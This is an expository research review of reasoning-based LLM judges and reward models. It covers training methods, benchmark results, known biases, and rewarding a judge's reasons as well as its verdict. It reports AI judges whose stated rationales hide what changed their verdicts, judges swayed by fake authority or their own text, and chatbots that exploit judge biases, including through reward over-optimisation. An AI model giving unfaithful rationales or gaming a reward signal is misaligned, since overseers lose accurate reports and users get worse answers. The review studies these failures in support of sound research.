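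### Rubrics, consistency and simulated discussion

RM-R1 gets a reward only for its verdict, but its prompt specifies the steps for reaching one. It first classifies the task as reasoning or chat. For a maths or coding problem, it solves the problem and compares both responses with its solution. For a chat task, it writes a weighted rubric, explains its choice of weights, and then assesses the responses, quoting or summarising them as evidence. For the lamp customer, a good rubric would give most weight to whether the reply confirms the refund.

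Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without copied reasoning judged mainly on relevance, coverage and clarity, and chose a bare list of eleven symptoms. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight and chose the other response, which explained seven. Its written reasoning criticized the list for including vision loss as a symptom untypical of the disease. However, sickle-cell disease is known to damage the retina, and the response RM-R1 preferred also includes a doubtful symptom, dark patches on the hands and feet. RM-R1 had the better rubric but did not apply it very accurately. Its verdict still matched the label, so it would have received the full reward in training.

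J1's developers changed the reward itself. In one version, a judgement earns a reward only if the judge picks the right response in both orders. The results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of pairs with verifiable answers, show what this does to the 8-billion-parameter judge:

| Version of the 8B judge | Accuracy in one order | Two-order accuracy | Verdict changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
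| Trained on one order per pair | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Trained on both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Rewarded only if right in both | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

The untrained judge's two-order accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Showing it both orders instead of one hardly helps, but rewarding consistency adds almost five points. Single-order accuracy doesn't rise, so the judge has become more consistent but no better at recognising the right answer.

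Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge to score each response alone, which makes the order of the responses irrelevant. The training data didn't need to include scores, because the judge was rewarded whenever it gave the better response in a pair a higher score. At 8 billion parameters, this raised two-order accuracy to 53.8%, with ties on 9.4% of pairs. The 70-billion-parameter version scored only 50.6% on human preferences, but averaging 32 scores for each response raised this to 65.1%.

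JudgePanel uses the most elaborate reward. Its training examples come from a discussion between several strong models. Three evaluators judge a pair of responses independently, discuss it if they disagree, and pass it to a final judge if they still can't agree. In one example, a user asks how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take 4 hours. Both responses give 16 hours. One evaluator prefers the clearer response. Another points out that both responses are wrong because the shirts dry at the same time, and the final judge calls a tie. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, then learns to write out the whole discussion by itself.

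Reinforcement learning then uses four rewards. The first depends on the verdict and on whether any error arose in the first opinions, the discussion or the final decision. The second is for discussion in which speakers change their minds for the better. The third is for holding a discussion only when it helps, and its heaviest penalty is for talking a correct majority into a wrong verdict. The fourth is for keeping to the required format.

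The training algorithm standardises each of the four rewards separately, then takes their weighted sum. The weights change during training because the judge learns the format within about 50 steps, after which the format reward has nothing more to teach it. If a reward averages 0.6 against a target of 0.9, the gap of 0.3 raises its weight. If the average is above the target, the weight slowly falls.

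### Gains over the untrained models

The most informative comparison is between each trained judge and the model it started from. All four papers report accuracy on RewardBench:

| Judge | Base model | What is rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | Right verdict | 85.8% | 91.4% |
| J1, larger | Llama 3.3 70B | Right verdict | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| J1, smaller | Llama 3.1 8B | Right verdict | 69.5% | 85.7% |
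| Think-RM | Llama 3.1 8B | Right verdict | 71.0% | 86.4% |
| JudgePanel | Qwen3-14B | Verdict, discussion, efficiency, format | – | 91.3% |

The same Llama model has two starting scores, probably because the prompts differ. The two 8-billion-parameter judges finish less than a point apart, although they were trained very differently. J1 learned from synthetic pairs with no example reasoning to copy, and its judgements settled at around 500 tokens during training. Think-RM learned from human labels and example reasoning, and its judgements averaged about 1,400 tokens on this benchmark. The extra length does not seem to have improved the score much here. J1's score is slightly inflated because its developers used RewardBench to choose which version of the model to keep.

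JudgePanel is compared mainly with other judges, not with the untrained Qwen3-14B it started from. It scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. Think-J, a 32-billion-parameter judge that also learned from examples and then by reinforcement learning, scored 63.7%. The two were much closer on RewardBench, at 91.3% and 90.5%. JudgePanel's lead may owe a good deal to Qwen3-14B, which is newer than the models most of its rivals started from. When Qian and colleagues adapted JudgePanel to each benchmark with a few hundred examples from related data, its JudgeBench score rose to 77.9%.

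RewardBench also no longer separates strong judges well. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, INF-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, had the top RewardBench score, 95.1%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores differences in style, INF-ORM scored 70.9% and the best version of RM-R1 scored 83.9%. On that benchmark's hard pairs, INF-ORM scored 44.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the same version of RM-R1 scored 76.7%.

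### Correct answers and human preferences

A sceptic could doubt that these gains apply to the lamp customer. Reinforcement learning is known to improve reasoning about maths and code, so a judge might score higher only because it solves problems better. If so, it would improve little on open-ended questions, where a label records a preference.

J1 provides the most direct test because its developers evaluated it on two large sets of pairs from the same benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE): 12,700 with verifiable answers and 10,200 on which Chatbot Arena users voted.

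| Judge and test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 70B, verifiable answers | 65.7% | 72.9% | 7.2 points |
| J1 70B, users' votes | 65.9% | 66.3% | 0.4 points |
| J1 8B, verifiable answers | 54.7% | 59.2% | 4.5 points |
| J1 8B, users' votes | 56.4% | 60.3% | 3.9 points |

The larger judge improved considerably at recognising correct answers, especially in maths, where it gained 12.9 points. Its improvement on users' votes was smaller than the sampling error of about half a point. The smaller judge improved on both measures, but it started close to chance and changed its verdict on 44% of the verifiable pairs when the order of the answers changed. Much of its gain on votes may come from learning to judge consistently, which the 70-billion-parameter model could already do better.

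Most of the larger judge's gain on verifiable answers doesn't depend on learning to judge, either. A version of the same Llama model trained to imitate 800,000 general reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, with no special training as a judge, scored 71.1% on verifiable answers and 66.1% on votes. DeepSeek-R1 itself, a far larger model, scored 76.5% and 68.0%. A scalar model had the best result on votes in the comparison, at 68.3%. Users often disagree about close pairs, so judges may not be able to score much higher.

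J1's 70-billion-parameter judge gained 12.7 points on RewardBench's hard chat pairs and 14.3 on safety, but only 5.3 on reasoning. RM-R1 gained about as much on hard chat as on reasoning. The chat gains are weaker evidence against the sceptic than they seem, because many of the hard chat pairs contain a definite mistake that a careful reader can find. They set a plain, correct response against a polished one that answers a slightly different request. J1's developers made their own training pairs in much the same way. Such mistakes probably also explain why Think-RM gained 17.3 points on chat in RM-Bench, more than it gained on maths, since that benchmark is built around small differences in content.

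So reasoning helps in both maths and conversation when something in the text makes one response worse, such as a false statement, an ignored instruction or a missing refund. The lamp example is therefore an easy case for these judges. Two replies that both confirm the refund, one brisk and one warm, would be harder to judge.

J1 never saw a human preference in training, which could also explain its poor gain on votes. Think-RM did, and Hong and colleagues trained a scalar model on the same 6,000 pairs. Their results on HelpSteer3, where human annotators supplied all the labels, allow a comparison by subject:

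| HelpSteer3 pairs | Untrained | Scalar model | Think-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 67.5% | 72.9% | 80.3% |
| General | 64.4% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Multilingual | 66.5% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| Science and technology | 63.0% | 69.6% | 67.9% |

Training on human preferences raised scores on general questions by about six points. But the scalar model gained just as much without generating any text, and Think-RM's higher average comes entirely from code. This is the strongest evidence for the sceptic's view, though it comes from one small base model and a few thousand pairs.

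RM-R1 provides some evidence to the contrary. Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1's base model, which has 32 billion parameters, on the same data to give only a verdict. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness with mostly open-ended material, it scored 65.9% and RM-R1 scored 73.0%. The verdict-only training may have caused part of this large gap by making the model worse, since a version trained on only about 9,000 examples scored slightly higher, at 66.9%. A model trained only to copy reasoning on those 9,000 examples scored 72.0%, so reinforcement learning added at most a point.

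A second version of RM-R1 started from a Qwen model that had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's general reasoning. On RM-Bench, it scored 11.6 points higher on maths and 7.3 points higher on code than the version that started from ordinary Qwen2.5-32B, but 1.1 points lower on chat. It also scored 3.2 points lower on RMB. Being better at solving problems evidently helps a model judge solutions, but does little to help it judge conversation.

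JudgePanel learned from users' votes, and it scores highest in its comparison on PPE's human preferences, with 45.6% against 41.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. These scores are much lower than J1's because the test has 16,038 pairs instead of 10,200, and the extra pairs are most likely ties. If Llama 3.3 70B had been right on 65.9% of the original pairs, as in J1's tests, and wrong on all the others, it would have scored 41.9%, close to the 41.7% that Qian and colleagues report. JudgePanel's training examples include ties, so some of its lead may come from predicting ties. Recognising that users will find two responses equally good is a real skill, but it differs from predicting which one they will prefer.

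Hong and colleagues also used their judges to train chatbots. The one trained with Think-RM won 47.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 chooses between a chatbot's answers and a reference model's. The one trained with a judge that had learned from short human-written explanations won 40.3%. But the Think-RM chatbot's answers were 17% longer, and after a correction for length the win rates were 31.6% and 31.9%. Think-RM's large lead on RM-Bench therefore made no visible difference to the chatbot. The two judges had been almost equally accurate, at 65.0% and 64.4%, on the kind of conversation used in this training.

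## Known biases of judge models and how far reasoning removes them

A judge model is biased if something other than the quality it should measure pushes its verdicts in a consistent direction. Chehbouni and colleagues treat bias as systematic error, which makes a measure less valid, whereas random error makes it less reliable. Researchers test for a bias by changing one feature that should not matter, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, and counting how many verdicts change.

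### Position

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of judge models, found that most of them had a position bias, favouring the first answer regardless of content. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that later work, including Shi and colleagues' *Judging the Judges*, found that 25% to 50% of verdicts changed when the answers swapped places.

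Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in spring 2026, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With no position bias, the answer shown first would win half the time. Its share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B therefore picked one position about 69% of the time. It was also the most repeatable of the 21 judges, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. It matched 64.5% of the labels on JudgeBench, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.289 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

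An average like this can hide a bias that changes direction. A judge that favoured the first answer on half the pairs and the second on the other half would average zero, even though swapping the answers would change every verdict. The share of verdicts that change after a swap is a safer measure, and its median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench's harder pairs.

Older open models do much worse. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, and 55.4% of the judges' verdicts changed when the order of the two answers was swapped. Random error alone can't explain this, because if a judge ignores position and picks Reply A with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. These judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time.

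Judging each pair in both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts conflict cancels a pure preference for one position. However, it doubles the number of judgments and discards any information in the conflicting verdicts, which occurred on more than half of the pairs for Awuni and colleagues' judges. Rewarding a judge for being right in both orders, as J1's developers did, makes conflicts less common.

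A stricter prompt takes less compute than reasoning, but it can make a judge miss real differences. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist requirements, so neither answer deserved to win. Llama 3.1 8B never called a tie. When shown each pair in both orders, it chose the same position both times on 58 pairs and the same answer on only two. Qwen2.5-32B declared a winner in about 26% of its verdicts, and a stricter prompt reduced that to zero. But when one answer met a single extra requirement, the stricter prompt lowered Qwen's success rate from 94% to 50%, because it now called ties.

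### Length, formatting and confident tone

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. The 2023 study tested for it with a "repetitive list" attack, which pads an answer with repeated material, and counted how often judges preferred the padded version. Judges that correctly called identical answers a tie still failed this test. Usami and colleagues note that systems giving answers with no content have also had high win rates on automatic benchmarks.

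Norman and colleagues report that length bias has almost disappeared, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. That figure seems suspiciously low. Chen and colleagues, who tested judges on overreaching scientific claims, also built predictors that used only surface features such as length and format. These reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the data Norman and colleagues used. If people's votes partly follow length, judges that match those votes more than 80% of the time should show some correlation with length too. A correlation across ordinary pairs also can't separate padding from useful detail.

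Better evidence comes from an experiment in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), in which another model made the worse answer in each pair wordier. Without reasoning, the small judge Qwen 3 4B changed its verdict on 41% of hard chat pairs.

Developers can correct for length after judging, as with the adjusted win rates that erased the lead of the chatbot trained with Think-RM. This takes little effort, but the judge remains biased, and the correction may penalise an answer that is longer because it contains more information. Usami and colleagues instead matched answers to within 20 words and 25% of each other's length, which means discarding every pair outside those limits.

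Training on altered pairs, for example many in which the padded answer is worse, could change the judge itself, but it risks teaching the judge to prefer short answers. RewardBench's designers tried to control for length by making the better answers no longer than the worse ones, but Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer gets 59.7% of the pairs right. A judge trained on such data could learn that bias, so the altered pairs need to include good long answers as well as bad ones.

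Formatting bias is a preference for features such as lists and bold text. Its size is harder to isolate because formatting often changes along with length and organisation. INF-ORM, a scalar model, scores below chance on RM-Bench's hard pairs, which suggests that style can lead a model to choose the wrong answer. Surface features alone predict between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections, so a judge with this bias may look accurate when tested on those collections.

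Confident tone misleads judges partly because they fail to notice when it is unjustified. Chen and colleagues compared edits that made a scientific claim cover more cases with edits that made it firmer, by removing a hedge or adding a word such as "consistently". Judges changed their verdicts 12.1 percentage points less often when a claim became firmer than when it became broader. All seven judges showed a difference in this direction, with and without reasoning. In the lamp customer's case, a judge might notice if a reply extended a refund promise to every product, but miss a change from "should arrive within five days" to "will arrive within five days".

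### A judge's own text and text from related models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported it for summaries of news articles and found that it correlated with models' ability to recognise their own writing. A strong model's answers may actually be better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared each judge's verdicts with those of three unrelated models. It found that response style and the data used in a judge's later training influence self-preference, and that changing them can reduce it.

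A judge may also choose its own bad answer simply because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. The competing answer stayed the same. Self-preference is then

(probability of choosing its own bad answer) − (probability of choosing the other model's bad answer)

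They reran four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. (The paper's headline figure of 89.6% is hard to use, because the abstract and the introduction describe it differently.) The results for Qwen2.5 judges on general instructions show how much the control matters:

| Judge size (parameters) | Chooses its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
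|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge is close to guessing and treats its own bad answers and another model's the same way, so the middle column, where it scores worst, overstates its self-preference. The largest judge makes far fewer mistakes of this kind, but about half of its remaining tendency to make them is specific to its own text.

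Judges also favour answers from models in their own family. Awuni and colleagues had models from four families judge answers from all four, but no model judged its own text. They held the answers fixed and changed the judge, because Qwen wrote the best answers and a Qwen judge might prefer them for their quality. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. The differences for Gemma, Yi and Llama were 8.4, 7.6 and 3.4 points. Controlling for human preferences on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the effect.

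The proposed explanation is that judges favor related models because their text is more familiar. On average, a judge gave each token of a related model's text a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This fits the finding in *Beyond the Surface* that style matters, but it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because related models share much else.

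A panel of judges from different model families reduces the effect of family preference. If one judge in four gives its relatives a lift of 7 points, the panel's average moves by less than 2. Such a panel needs four judgements per pair instead of one, or eight if each judge sees both orders. Fairness also depends on which models are competing, because a model with no relative on the panel gets no lift. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. A panel also can't remove errors that its members share, such as a preference for the first answer.

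### Cited authority and labels that go unmentioned

Authority bias is the tendency to trust a citation or an expert's endorsement without checking it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judge models openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. A developer can test for this by adding an invented reference to an otherwise unchanged answer.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached false labels to answers. Their judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence after each pair described each answer as recent or from 1950, or as the work of an expert, a person, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels without moving the answers.

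GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950, but 42% of the time with the labels reversed. Labeling the source as an expert rather than unknown raised the rate from 44% to 62%. Gemini's largest shift was on stories, where it chose the first one 83% of the time with a human label and 61% with a language-model label. Some other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

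None of the rationales mentioned a label. They cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead. A date might be a fair reason to distrust an old scientific explanation, but then the rationale should mention it. The required format put the choice before the reason, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. The results therefore show only that an explanation written after a verdict can leave out what changed the verdict, and a judge that reasons first might behave differently.

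A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), used six judges and the same format, and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most judges' rationales still did not mention the dates. On explanations, 46% of Gemma 3 27B's rationales and 57% of Qwen3 235B's did mention them, but swapping the dates still moved the two judges' choices by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the dates did not remove the bias. On stories, only 0% and 5% of their rationales mentioned the dates, and the shifts were 31 and 29 points. Reading these two judges' rationales would therefore have revealed the bias on explanations but missed it on stories.

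A developer can easily remove labels before judging, but can't simply delete a citation inside an answer, because it may be part of what makes the answer good. Checking whether the citation is real requires a search or a human reviewer.

### What changes when the judge reasons

Supporters of reasoning argue that it makes a judge compare what the answers say before it chooses, which should reduce the influence of order, length and labels. Sceptics reply that a model's reasoning can simply justify the verdict it would have given anyway, and that a misleading cue has more chances to affect a long chain of reasoning. *Reliability without Validity* can't settle this disagreement, because Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it.

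Jayarao and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, since they tested the same Qwen 3 4B model with reasoning on and off. The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same after each change:

| Change to the prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the other order | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Worse answer made wordier | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
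| Named author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Author's demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence about an assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |

Every average improves with reasoning, but part of the gain probably comes from steadier judging rather than less bias, since some verdicts would have changed even with an identical prompt. The irrelevant sentence, about volunteering at an animal shelter, gives a rough estimate of how many. On hard chat pairs, it changed 15.9% of verdicts without reasoning and 10.9% with it, while the wordier answer changed 40.6% and 28.1%. The extra effect of length fell from about 25 points to 17, so most of it remained. Author names were the exception, changing slightly more verdicts on both sets of chat pairs when the judge reasoned.

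In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with close relatives that do not reason at length. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to reason like R1, with Llama 3.3 itself. They falsely told each model that most people, or an authority, supported the wrong answer. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, over four sets of preference pairs and multiple-choice questions in four subjects. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

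| False claim and material | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasons) | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B (reasons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, preference pairs | 32.5 | 20.5 | 36.5 | 27.8 |
| Majority, factual questions | 3.3 | 2.3 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Authority, preference pairs | 0.3 | −2.5 | 0.8 | −3.0 |
| Authority, factual questions | 22.0 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 19.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority opinion, but on preference pairs both reasoning models lost less accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts. Both still lost a lot. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, lost only about 7 points, so the choice of model mattered more than reasoning did. On factual questions, the effect of authority was half as large for the reasoning model in the DeepSeek pair but larger for the one in the Llama pair. That increase is uncertain because R1-70B's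 accuracy on history questions with no false claim ranged from 31% to 75% across experiments.

The authority result matters for judges because it appears on questions with a correct answer, where reasoning should help most. In a chemistry example from Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer, then switched to the one the false authority supported. They think models defer to authority when they lack confidence. A judge may therefore give a fake citation more weight when it can't verify the claim.

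The non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 prefers the last answer more strongly than R1 does, although Wang and colleagues also describe this preference as characteristic of reasoning models. Averaged over the four preference sets, V3 was about 35 points more accurate when the right answer came second, compared with 11 points for R1. In the Llama family, the direction of the bias changed. On the set with the largest effects, Llama 3.3 was 25 points more accurate when the right answer came first, while R1-70B was 11 points more accurate when it came second. Reasoning reduced position bias in both families on that set, but applying a correction for Llama 3.3's first-answer preference to R1-70B would have made R1-70B worse.

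Reasoning has reduced self-preference less. Roytburg and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step before choosing. With their control in place, they found only limited evidence that this reduced self-preference, despite earlier claims. This result would be expected if self-preference comes from familiarity, because the judge's reasoning comes from the same model to which the text is familiar.

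Instructions to resist bias work unevenly, even on reasoning models. The five models in Wang and colleagues' study averaged 64% accuracy on one preference set, but 47% after false claims about majority opinion were added. A warning about specific biases raised this to 66%, a general instruction to check for bias to 57%, and five worked examples to 74%. Since 74% is well above the original 64%, the examples must have improved the models' judging in general as well as their resistance to bias. On chemistry questions, the specific warning lowered accuracy by two points and the general instruction raised it by eight. Neither instruction did much to reduce position bias.

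Reasoning may also introduce a bias. Wang and colleagues suspected that models trained on long deliberation treat earlier text as intermediate reasoning and later text as the conclusion. When they inserted a phrase that sounds like someone pausing to think again between the two answers, the DeepSeek models became more likely to choose the second. They call this "superficial reflection bias". DeepSeek-V3 showed it too, so a model does not need to write out long reasoning to have the bias. Wang and colleagues attribute the DeepSeek-V3 result to training data that the DeepSeek models share.

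## The view that a judge's reasons must be right, not only its verdict

Most reinforcement learning for judges rewards a correct verdict regardless of the judge's reasons. In the lamp case, a judge could choose Reply A for its tidy layout and get the same reward as a judge that noticed the refund. In early 2026 several groups argued that developers should also check the reasons, mainly because of what happens when a judge is used to train another model.

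If a judge gives higher scores to tidy layouts, a support system trained with it may learn to write well-formatted replies that leave out the refund. The judge would have looked accurate before training, because the tidier reply in the test pairs was usually also the more helpful one. Training can produce replies unlike any in the test, and in those replies a tidy layout may no longer indicate helpfulness.

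In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say the problem arises because a judge choosing between only two verdicts can guess the right one. They compared judges' critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs with those of human annotators. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1.

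### Counting correct verdicts with bad reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a right verdict reached for the wrong reason "spurious correctness". In its example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response sympathises and gives advice in bullet points, and the other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The first response is better because it is kind, so a judge that chooses it for its bullet points is only spuriously correct.

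To measure how often this happens, they had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each pair in three benchmarks. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, Gemini received the correct label and explained it. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of several human annotators into one explanation. Gemini then picked out the decisive points in the reference, looked for them in the judge's rationale, and accepted or rejected the rationale. A vague remark, such as that one response is more detailed, was not enough. Two measures follow:

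spurious correctness = correct verdicts with rejected reasons / all correct verdicts

fidelity score = correct verdicts with accepted reasons / all verdicts

Qwen3-14B, for example, chose the right response on 74.1% of HelpSteer3 pairs. Gemini rejected the reasons behind 40.0% of those correct verdicts, leaving a fidelity score of 44.5%.

Stronger judges did much better. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5's spurious correctness was 11.7% with extended reasoning and 20.5% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model also improved with extended reasoning, but DeepSeek-V3.2 got worse on all three benchmarks. RM-R1 has a similar exception. The version that started from a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 is better at judging maths and code than the version built on ordinary Qwen, but its spurious correctness was higher, at 50.7% against 32.9%.

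Training on verdicts alone can make the reasons worse. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Lai and colleagues therefore trained another version that received a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and a second model accepted the reasons, and 0 otherwise. Its accuracy was 76.3% and its spurious correctness was 29.2%.

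### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give a judge's rationale partial credit instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. They had GPT-5 split human annotators' comments on HelpSteer3 pairs into single reasons, dropping generic ones, and kept pairs with three to seven reasons. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance, and another model matches them to the human ones. Each reason can be used in only one match, so a judge can't cover the whole list with one broad statement. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovers.

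One test pair contains adverts for a game called "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. The human annotator preferred the second response and gave four reasons, including that the first left out the game's name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second response. The larger model, o3, counted the characters, noticed the missing name, and gave three of the annotator's four reasons. The smaller model praised the emoji and the clear labels, and gave none of the four.

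In training, the reward also depends on the order of the reasons:

rationale reward = sum of P(k) over the matched positions k / number of human reasons

final reward = rationale reward × verdict reward

P(k) is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match a human reason, and the verdict reward is 1 or 0.

Suppose an annotator gives three reasons for preferring Reply A in the lamp case: it confirms the refund, it gives the date the money will arrive, and Reply B dwells on packing standards. One judgement chooses A because it is professional, clear and well organised, and lastly because it confirms the refund. The only match is fourth, so P(4) is 1/4 and the rationale reward is 0.25 / 3 = 0.08. A second judgement chooses A and lists the refund, the date, the clear wording and the packing standards. Its rationale reward is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.92. Training on verdicts alone would give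 both judgements a reward of 1. A judgement that gave the second list but chose B would get 0 under either method.

Wang, Wang and colleagues add the two rewards instead of multiplying them. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a right one earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 1 if its main points are similar enough to those in a human critique. Suppose that GRPO draws four judgements of the lamp pair: two correct ones with the good list, one correct one with the poor list, and one wrong one. Their advantages would be:

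| Judgement | Verdict only | Rewards multiplied | Rewards added (largest bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, good reasons | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| Right verdict, poor reasons | +0.58 | −0.90 | −0.30 |
| Wrong verdict | −1.73 | −1.09 | −1.51 |

Multiplying the scores for verdict and reasons gives a correct verdict with poor reasons almost as low a reward as a wrong verdict, while adding them gives it a higher one. But a low reward discourages poor reasons only if the group also contains better ones. If six of eight judgements chose A with the poor list and two chose B, the six would each receive a reward of 0.08 but still have an advantage of +0.58, the same as if their reasons had not been checked.

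In tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1%, while the multiplied reward raised it to 37.2%. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% after training on verdicts alone, and fell to almost zero with the multiplied reward. A 14-billion-parameter judge was also more accurate with the multiplied reward, scoring 79.1% on JudgeBench compared with 70.0% without it.

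Human critiques are expensive, so a model that could assess reasons by itself would be useful. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried this on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed 73% of them correctly when it judged the critique directly and 92% when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. GPT-5 mini assessed 49% and 86% correctly. The researchers then trained a scalar model on the pairs that had human critiques to estimate the reward for pairs that had none. They had to keep updating it as the judge's writing changed, because otherwise its estimates got worse.

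### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Researchers knew well before reasoning judges that a reward model could be a good judge and a bad teacher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones on its labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell. This is called over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the stand-in's score with

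score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance between the trained language model and its starting point, α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly they fade. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. Larger reward models generally allowed more improvement before the decline, so training with better judges produced better models in that experiment.

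Benchmark accuracy is a weaker guide. According to Lai and colleagues, RewardBench 2 found in 2025 that its scores correlated closely with results from best-of-n selection but often failed to predict model quality after reinforcement learning.

The clearest case is their own comparison, in which they trained two copies of the same chatbot, Qwen3-8B, with two judges that were almost equally accurate. RRM-32B, a judge trained on verdicts, scored 74.7% on HelpSteer3 and Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, and their scores were within a point of each other on the two other benchmarks. But RRM-32B's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 59.0%, against 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Both copies' rewards rose steadily during training, but on independent tests the copy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. However, the two judges also differ in size and in how their developers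 trained them, so the quality of their reasons is only one possible explanation.

They repeated the chatbot's training with six other judges, including Qwen3-14B again. The judges' scores below are for HelpSteer3. The last column shows the chatbot's average score on eight tests of maths, science, code, instruction following and conversation. Its average before training was 53.9.

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score | Chatbot's average |
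|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict rewarded | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, verdict and reasons rewarded | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict rewarded | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, verdict and reasons rewarded | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

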